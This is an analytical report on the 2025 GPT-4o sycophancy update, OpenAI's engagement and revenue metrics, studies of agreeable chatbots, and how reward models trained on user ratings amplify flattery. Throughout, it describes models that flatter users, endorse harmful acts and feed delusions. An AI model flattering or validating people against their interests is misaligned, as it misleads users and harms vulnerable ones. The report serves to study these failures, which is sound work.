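# Engagement metrics and ChatGPT's personality: the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and the fight over the model's retirement

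## ChatGPT, GPT-4o and why daily use matters to OpenAI

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model that answered ChatGPT's users by default, and within days people were complaining that the chatbot called them geniuses and praised whatever they proposed. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after it had reached everyone, and gave its account of what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In August 2025 OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had not expected the backlash, according to the introduction to an interview with him that month, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying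 users, who kept it until February 2026.

OpenAI calls the April fault sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI earns more when people like ChatGPT and keep coming back to it, and both of those things helped decide which version of GPT-4o the public got. It is harder to establish how far commercial pressure changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI's published account mostly overlaps with that of reporters who interviewed its staff, and much of what critics believe about motives is inference.

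### How OpenAI updates a ChatGPT model

GPT-4o is a model that OpenAI added to its ChatGPT product in May 2024. By 2 May 2025 the company counted five major updates to it focused on personality and helpfulness, so a person who used GPT-4o for that whole year used about half a dozen versions under one name.

A language model first learns from large amounts of text. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how it answers and what personality it shows. OpenAI describes two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, and OpenAI scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several of these scores, called reward signals, including whether an answer is correct,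 whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's public document on how its models should behave) and whether users like it. OpenAI also decides how much each signal counts, and different weights can produce models with quite different personalities.

An update usually starts as many small changes, which engineers test separately and then combine. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes this work for the April 2025 update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe, and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Employees used the name HH for the version that OpenAI released and GG for the March version before it.

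OpenAI then checks each candidate in several ways. Offline evaluations use fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness before the model reaches any user. Staff also talk with the candidate and judge how it behaves, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations can block a launch, though in spring 2025 they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot strong enough to affect a user's wellbeing, relationships or obligations, but did not yet check for it before release.

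The last step is an A/B test, in which a small number of randomly chosen users get the new version and OpenAI compares them with users of the old one. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and what it calls usage patterns. The ratings and choices are user-approval signals, meaning data on which answers people liked. Usage patterns are engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a product. If the results satisfy OpenAI, it releases the model to everyone. After that, it still has one quick way to change the model's behavior, which is to rewrite the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. This requires no retraining. OpenAI did it on the Sunday night after the April release, while the full return to the earlier model took about a day longer.

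Users' reactions can thus affect a model twice. Their ratings can serve as a reward signal during training, and ratings and usage then help OpenAI decide whether to release the finished model. If training introduces a bias towards pleasing answers, the release decision may not catch it, because it relies on such similar measures.

### How use becomes money

Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. They become valuable to OpenAI when they subscribe, see advertisements, or add to the user count that investors consider.

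The standard subscription costs $20 a month. Turley said in an August 2025 interview, excerpted on Willison's weblog (Willison, 2025), that he chose the price with the help of a four-question survey on the chat service Discord, after some debate about charging slightly more. Because the fee is flat, a subscriber who asks three questions a month pays as much as one who asks three hundred, but has much less reason to renew. OpenAI must replace each subscriber who cancels before the business can grow. It also told investors about new subscriptions, reporting in an early 2026 funding announcement that January and February were on track to be its largest months ever for new subscribers.

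In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of ads below ChatGPT's answers for adults in the United States on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. By early December, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year, according to OpenAI's chief financial officer in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure followed the Cyber Monday shopping spike; the rate before the holiday period was $2 billion.

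In the third quarter of 2026, the most recent full quarter, nearly 100 million people, or about 8.5% of weekly users, were paying users, according to 孙 (2026), *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, a Chinese digest of reporting by The Information and of a television interview with the same finance chief. Consumer revenue grew 20% on the previous quarter and made up roughly half of the $10 billion total, or about $5 billion. By comparison, OpenAI had predicted nearly $10 billion from ChatGPT for the whole of 2025, according to Goldman (2025), *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

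A $20-a-month subscription brings in $240 a year. Advertising, at its holiday rate of $3 billion a year, brings in less than $3 for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who do not pay. If 1% of those users took out a $20 subscription, OpenAI would gain about $2.6 billion a year, nearly as much as it makes from all its advertising at that rate, though the real gain would be smaller because some would choose the cheaper plan. People who have stopped opening the app are unlikely to subscribe, and this is the plainest commercial reason for OpenAI to care whether free users come back.

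Investors matter because OpenAI spends far more than it earns. It made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on that $10 billion of quarterly revenue, according to documents seen by the Wall Street Journal and cited in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). In late 2025, as Goldman notes, the company was counting on raising a further $100 billion and had to keep subscription revenue growing to satisfy investors. OpenAI has long used the size of its audience to attract funding. *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), which announced a $40 billion investment on 31 March 2025, less than four weeks before the sycophantic update, gives only one fact about the state of the business, that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports the latest valuation, from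 a funding round that OpenAI was still completing.

| Date | Weekly users | Valuation of OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 500 million | $300 billion | OpenAI |
| 4 August 2025 | 700 million | | Willison |
| November 2025 | 800 million | $500 billion | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion | $1.25 trillion (round incomplete) | 孙; The Straits Times |

OpenAI's valuation per weekly user was about $600 in March 2025, $625 that November and a little over $1,000 in autumn 2026. The valuation and the audience grew at almost the same rate during 2025, the year of both GPT-4o episodes, and the valuation grew faster only afterwards, though two data points from 2025 prove little about how investors set it. Business customers probably explain part of the later difference. At the start of 2026 consumers supplied about 60% of revenue, and by August companies supplied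 more than half, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. OpenAI therefore depended more on ChatGPT's popularity in 2025 than it does now.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a December 2026 memo that near-term revenue was now the company's most important metric, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. He classed weekly users among the "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". OpenAI still plans to enlarge its audience, but Brockman explained how use leads to revenue, and that it doesn't do so automatically, about as plainly as anyone at the company has.

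### How OpenAI began to count its users

OpenAI did not think this way when it began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. Turley joined in the summer of 2022 to help it develop products that would make money. He had worked at the file-storage company Dropbox and the grocery-delivery company Instacart, which improve their products by watching what customers do with them. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company, which it later bought, to track things including hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT.

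Some of the staff disliked the idea, and Turley remembers it as "controversial". Until then a project had succeeded if the researchers' demonstration impressed people, as the image generator DALL-E had. He recalls colleagues asking why it would matter "if people use the thing or not". The objection had substance. Unlike a demonstration of what a system can do, a usage count measures how the system fits into people's habits, so a team working to raise the count may end up trying to change those habits.

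Turley is describing his own part in these events, on the record, and has no obvious reason to invent the quarrel. The next step relies on reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who write that by April 2025 the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for Turley and the product team. This share is called the return rate, or retention, and can also be measured monthly. The reporters also found that the return rate counted in HH's favour when OpenAI chose among the candidates.

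Turley has said publicly that he prefers a slower measure, long-term retention. Asked on a podcast to divide 100 points among all possible metrics, he gave it every point and said that a product shows durable value if people are "coming back in three months", according to Stellar Moments, a site that summarises podcasts. Buteau quotes a very similar remark from OpenAI's own podcast. ChatGPT does unusually well by this standard. For most products, the share of a group of new users who are still active falls and then at best levels off. ChatGPT's share falls and then rises, a curve that Lenny's Newsletter says "smiles", because people who leave come back months later and use it more than before.

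Three months is a sensible period for telling a lasting benefit from a passing novelty, but it was too long for judging individual updates to GPT-4o, because HH replaced GG after about four weeks. A trial that fits that schedule can show whether people come back the next day or the next week, and employees described a difference in daily return to the Times. The long-term measure may well have guided strategy, but OpenAI had to use a faster one to choose between two versions of the model.

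### Time spent and return rate

OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive, and that it watches whether they return because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". She was repeating, almost word for word, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August 2025, in the week of the GPT-5 launch. In that post, OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by "time spent or clicks" and cares more whether people leave having done what they came for, though it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked; for example, a user might have ChatGPT book a doctor's appointment without opening the app. On the same day, OpenAI introduced reminders that suggest a break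 during long sessions.

This is consistent, because time spent and daily return can rank the same users in opposite order. Someone who asks ChatGPT a five-minute question every morning uses it for 35 minutes a week and comes back every day, while someone who talks with it for three hours every Sunday uses it for 180 minutes and comes back once a week. A company that maximised time spent would want more users like the second, and one that maximised daily return would want more like the first. The break reminder reduces time spent but doesn't affect daily return, provided the user is back the next day.

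Return rate is also a better guide to income than time spent for a business that relies on subscriptions. A social network that sells advertising earns more the longer people stay, because it can show them more ads. OpenAI collects the same $20 however long the conversation, and every additional answer adds to its computing bill. It needs subscribers to feel, when the next payment is due, that ChatGPT is part of their weekly routine. OpenAI comes close to saying this when it argues that its goals match the user's, because someone whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". OpenAI was therefore sincere when it disowned time spent as a goal in August 2025, but it gave up very little income by doing so.

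OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent is harder to keep now that the company has plans to sell ads. When it announced those plans in January 2026, it repeated the promise: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged this pledge harder to keep than the others OpenAI made about ads. The ad placement supports that judgment, because ads beneath answers give the company a reason to want more answers.

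The claim about return rate has a different weakness, unrelated to advertising. OpenAI treats a return visit as evidence that ChatGPT was useful. That is fair when someone comes back with another spreadsheet to fix, but someone who comes back each evening to hear that a business idea is brilliant raises the return rate just as much.

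## What user approval and frequent use fail to measure

A thumbs-up has much the same weakness as a return visit. It records that someone liked an answer, usually just after reading it and before acting on it. People who ask whether a contract is sound, or whether to quit a job, often ask because they can't judge the answer themselves. If the advice is bad, they may find out weeks later, and few will go back to change the rating. When the advice is about a quarrel, it may harm someone other than the user, such as a partner who never gets an apology, and that person can't rate the answer.

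### Answers that people like

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 11,587 prompts about social situations. The prompts were 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had voted that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 disputes. A language model sorted the answers by whether they endorsed what the user had done.

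On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On ordinary advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the gap was 48%. The paper's chart seems to measure that gap in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the forum disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The Decoder, a news site, describes someone who asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that you take your rubbish with you when there are no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

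These rates exclude answers that took no clear side, which were the majority on two of the three sets of prompts. The typical model took a position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts, so an endorsement rate of 47% amounts to roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements. The human rate in the forum disputes is zero because the researchers chose only posters who had lost the vote. Still, a model that sides with half of those posters is a poor guide to how other people will see a dispute.

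Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how such answers affect readers. In two experiments, participants imagined they were in the wrong in a forum dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an agreeable or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt, how willing they were to make amends, and how likely they were to return to the same adviser.

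| Effect of the agreeable reply, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | Real dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Likelihood of returning | +13% | higher (no percentage given) | +13% |

People also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. Among participants who wrote to the other person in the dispute, three quarters of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an agreeable one. The researchers wrote some replies in a warm, human style and others in a flat, machine-like one, but the style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.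 Making flattering answers sound less warm would therefore probably do little to reduce these effects.

So the reply that left people less willing to apologise would have scored higher on both ratings and return visits. It affected people's judgement much less in real disputes than in imagined ones, but it affected their wish to return equally in both.

But the experiments probably overstate how much flattery attracts people. The only alternative was a reply telling people they had behaved badly, so some of the gap may reflect dislike of being criticised. Participants predicted whether they would return, and nobody checked whether they did. Nobody knows who was in the right in the live chats, so reluctance to apologise was not always a mistake.

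Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed the problem of comparison by adding a neutral chatbot. They built all their chatbots on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and gave each different instructions. They also had to run the neutral chatbot's answers through a model a second time to remove leftover praise. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly about a personal problem with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance.

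Those who preferred the agreeable chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the agreeable chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising people's strengths, but not for information. People can evidently tell comfort from information when asked about each separately, but a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers combines them into a single rating.

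AI companies have collected people's votes on chatbot answers for years, and researchers have checked whether those votes favour flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, examined 15,000 pairs of answers. The researchers had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then calculated which features predicted the answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%, and people were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

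Agreement is often correct, and a preference for it is a problem only when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, tried to separate the two cases by using a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that were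 true.

This is good evidence that people don't always reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's own side-by-side comparisons, since its voters are ordinary users choosing the answer they like. When Chatbot Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader marked as invalid, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim in Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. How much a set of votes rewards flattery therefore depends on who votes and what they are asking about. Collecting more votes from the same people reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias they share, and a company that trains a model on those votes will pass the bias on to it.

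### Whether the appeal lasts

Two randomised trials that followed people for several weeks give only limited support to the idea that a company could correct for flattery by waiting for users to tire of it. If users do tire of it, the three-month return rate that Turley favours might reveal a problem that thumbs-up ratings miss.

Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the agreeable chatbot felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew with time. They also found their conversations more helpful than people with the other chatbots did. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

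The trial found a small harm. People with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, and the researchers found no significant effect on their intellectual humility or general mood. The satisfaction result came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery is most likely to matter. Three weeks of regular use did not put people off the agreeable chatbot, which weakens the hope that users will see through a flattering model with time.

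Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that the appeal of a warm chatbot fades. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, so that its answers contained more or less humour, simulated emotion and talk about itself. This changed the model's warmth, which is different from sycophancy, and the researchers did not set out to change how often it agreed with people. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, from very cold to very warm, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

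After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more. They never found the warm versions more helpful. The researchers conclude that short-term ratings, the kind companies typically use in training, overestimate how much people will like a warm model in the long run.

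Attachment, by contrast, increased over the month. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster among people with a warm version. Across all versions, 23% of participants became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. The researchers estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one adds about one person to that group. After a month, warmth had made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health.

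Attachment and enjoyment can therefore move in opposite directions, and a return rate measures something closer to attachment. Someone who keeps opening the app out of attachment after the pleasure has worn off counts as a success in the daily return rate, and perhaps in the three-month rate. Neither trial tested this directly, because the researchers scheduled the conversations and could not see who would have come back unprompted. Moderate warmth had the largest effects on both liking and attachment, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that this level is only slightly above that of a typical 2025 model.

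### What heavy use says about a user

A month before the April update, OpenAI had evidence about its heaviest users from two linked studies with the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a November 2024 survey with 4,076 responses, of which 1,743 came from "power users", people who on at least one day had ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's voice mode by messages sent. The rest came from randomly selected voice users. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to report distress when its voice or personality changed, although only a minority in either group considered it a friend. People chose whether to answer, so the survey cannot show how common these feelings were among all users.

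The researchers also ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations to detect signs such as affection or seeking emotional support. Even among about 6,000 power users, most showed any given sign rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the most emotional tenth, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations. This group would barely affect an average across all users.

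Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report the month-long trial in detail. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomised both the form of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and the topic (personal, non-personal or whatever the participant liked), which made nine groups of about 109 people.

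The researchers did not randomise how long people talked beyond the minimum. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. People who spent longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. These findings attracted the most attention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the results surprised the researchers, who had begun the work because they were concerned about the new voice mode.

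These findings don't establish that longer use caused the problems. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more because they are lonely, and someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and have more free evenings to use it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that can't account for events during the month. For dependence and problematic use, the starting scores date from the end of the first week, when people had already been using the chatbot for several days. The study also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They write in one heading that daily use "impacts" loneliness, which is a stronger claim than the design supports.

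Even comparisons between the randomised groups need care. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people using either voice were somewhat less lonely and less dependent than people using text. But the form of the chatbot also affected how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. Adjusting for something that the assignment changed weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides. The difference in minutes needs no such adjustment and is sound evidence that a company's design choices affect how much people use a chatbot.

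Studies of companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners, face the same difficulty. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively. It noted that chatbots may replace human company, but also that unhappy people may seek chatbots out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people over time and found that early use was linked to later wellbeing only indirectly, through how much people were still using chatbots at the follow-up. Because the researchers measured that use at the same time as they measured wellbeing again, unhappiness could still have been driving the use.

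To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot a lot or a little. Kirk and colleagues came fairly close by comparing their daily users with 1,506 others who had a single conversation at the start of the month. Daily conversations about politics were associated with slightly better emotional health, and daily conversations about personal matters were associated with no difference. The researchers did not assign the two groups at random, but the comparison shows no sign that a few minutes a day harms the average person.

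Heavy use may make people lonelier, or loneliness may make people use ChatGPT more, but neither explanation supports the idea that ChatGPT best serves the people who return most often. In the first case, a company that rewards frequent use is rewarding harm. In the second, the company is counting some of its loneliest customers among its most satisfied. Which explanation is right hardly matters for judging the return rate as a measure, but it matters a great deal for deciding what OpenAI is to blame for and how to fix the problem.

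### Rare crises among hundreds of millions

Average effects in these trials are small and the worst reported harms are rare, but those harms can still involve many people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

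OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and said its system has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. With a condition this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Suppose that only 80,000 of the 800 million users, or one in 10,000, showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system found all of them but also wrongly flagged six in every 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 560,000 people, the same number as OpenAI's estimate, and only one in seven would be a real case. The system could also undercount, since it reads only what people type and will miss anyone who hides their symptoms or doesn't mention them. The attachment estimate is even less certain, because it depends on OpenAI's own definition of where healthy use ends and there is no medical diagnosis to check it against.

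Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. That would be 40 to 120 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. But being prone to delusions is different from having a crisis, so this larger number estimates how many users might be vulnerable to a flattering chatbot and does not contradict the 0.07%.

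None of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT made ill. Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and among 800 million people many would have symptoms in any week. To estimate ChatGPT's contribution, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or users of one version with users of another. OpenAI's figures don't allow the second comparison for the most relevant period, the spring, when the more flattering versions of GPT-4o were in use. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress then, and the sample it analysed was taken after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o.

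The best evidence for that spring and the following summer comes from individual cases. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). Nine went to hospital and three died, and some of the deaths led to lawsuits. According to the newspaper, ChatGPT told a New York accountant that he was living in a simulated reality, and told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

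A collection like this can show that such crises happen and how serious they get. Where the conversations survive, it can also show what the chatbot wrote as someone's beliefs grew stranger, which no survey does. But it can't give a rate, because reporters learn of cases when users, relatives or lawyers come forward. The true number is almost certainly higher than 50, but nobody knows by how much. The collection also can't show what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT. OpenAI's estimate of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is more than 10,000 times the newspaper's count, and the number of people ChatGPT seriously harmed could be almost anywhere between the two.

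Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people caught up in conversations that went badly wrong came back daily, for many hours at a time. Suppose OpenAI tried a new version on 100,000 users, of whom 0.07%, or 70 people, would normally show signs of psychosis or mania. If the new version doubled that number, and all 70 additional people began to return every day, the daily return rate would rise by at most 0.07 of a percentage point. So small a rise would be easy to miss, and anyone who noticed it would count it in the new version's favour.

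## How user ratings became a training signal

Biased ratings change a chatbot only if a company trains on them. The company first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers users will like, then uses those predictions as scores while training the chatbot. It needs the predictions because the chatbot writes many new answers during reinforcement learning that no user sees. OpenAI has not published the details of its reward models, but researchers at Meta have described theirs, and the basic formulas are standard.

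### From a click to a score

Suppose ChatGPT shows someone two answers and the person picks one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and predicts the choice from the difference between the scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Engineers train the reward model on recorded choices, adjusting it so that the answers people picked score higher than the ones they passed over. The reward model receives the text of the conversation and the two answers, but no information about whether the advice later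 worked.

A thumbs-up involves only one answer, so there is no difference to calculate. The reward model instead estimates the probability of approval directly:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(u(conversation, answer))

Here u is a score that the model learns from past thumbs ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes models of this kind that Meta built for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

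When someone chooses between two answers to the same question, their mood is the same for both, so the choice mostly reflects the answers. A thumbs-up involves no second answer, so it can reflect anything about the conversation. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied a lot between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. Their model could therefore predict reactions fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the answer. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

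### Who clicks

Few people react to a chatbot's messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. They trained a reward model on a million examples, including 100,000 with hearts, which take about 100 million messages to collect at that rate. They labelled the other 900,000 as not loved, although many must have come from people who liked the answer but didn't bother to press and hold it to add a heart.

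The hearts also came disproportionately from conversations involving personal writing, recommendations and what the researchers call "AI bonding". People often used them to end a chat warmly and seldom gave one to a refusal, even when refusing was right. Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern in thumbs-up ratings. People tended to skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asked a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that followed, or to the goodbye at the end, where flattery is common. A chatbot trained on those ratings would learn to answer immediately, though someone asking whether to leave a marriage may be better served by a few questions first.

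People who rate answers often also count for more. Someone who rates twenty answers supplies twenty positive or negative examples, while someone who follows bad advice and stops using ChatGPT without rating it supplies none. OpenAI hasn't published how many ChatGPT users click the thumbs or what they are discussing when they do. Its side-by-side comparisons probably reach a wider group because ChatGPT prompts users to choose, but people can still choose after a glance.

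### How training enlarges a small preference

One might expect a model trained on these scores to end up about as flattering as its users prefer. It can end up much more so. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on human preferences, which is to raise the model's average score without moving it too far from the original model. The ideal solution has a simple form:

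new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The number β measures how hard the company optimises. The model stays close to the original when β is small and moves towards whatever scores best as β grows.

In an invented example, a model writes flattering and candid answers equally often, and users choose the flattering one 55% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference is a lead of 0.2 in score. With β at 1, training produces a model that flatters 55% of the time, matching the votes. With the same user preference, the model flatters 73% of the time with β at 5 and 88% with β at 10. The result also depends on how often the original model flattered. If it had done so only 1% of the time, training with β at 10 would raise that to about 7%.

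Shapira and colleagues show that under light optimisation, agreement with users' false beliefs increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate even when correcting answers score higher on average. Score gaps favouring agreement were common in their experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

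### Weighing approval against other rewards

With enough weight, a reward for accuracy can outweigh one for approval. The simplest way to combine two rewards is a weighted sum:

total = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × approval reward

In another invented example, a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward, which stands for accuracy and good conduct, and 0.4 on approval. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the candid answer totals 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering answer totals 0.5 + 0.4w. The flattering answer therefore scores higher once w exceeds 0.375.

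| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Suppose that approval starts with no weight and that engineers develop three changes, each of which shifts the balance as much as adding 0.15 to w. The candid answer stays ahead after any one or two of these changes. With all three, the flattering answer moves ahead, and reinforcement learning begins to make flattery more common instead of less. An engineer who tested each change separately and checked only which answer won would find nothing wrong, but one who measured the margin would see it fall from 0.30 to 0.18 after a single change.

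### OpenAI's explanation of the April update

OpenAI says the April 2025 update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. To make better use of feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It reasonably argued that this signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

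Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The company says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift.

Adding a reward can weaken an existing one even if the existing one's weight stays the same. Han and colleagues, for instance, trained a model with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, then added approval at up to 0.3. With approval at 0.3, helpfulness still had a weight of 0.7, but its share of the total fell from 70% to 54%.

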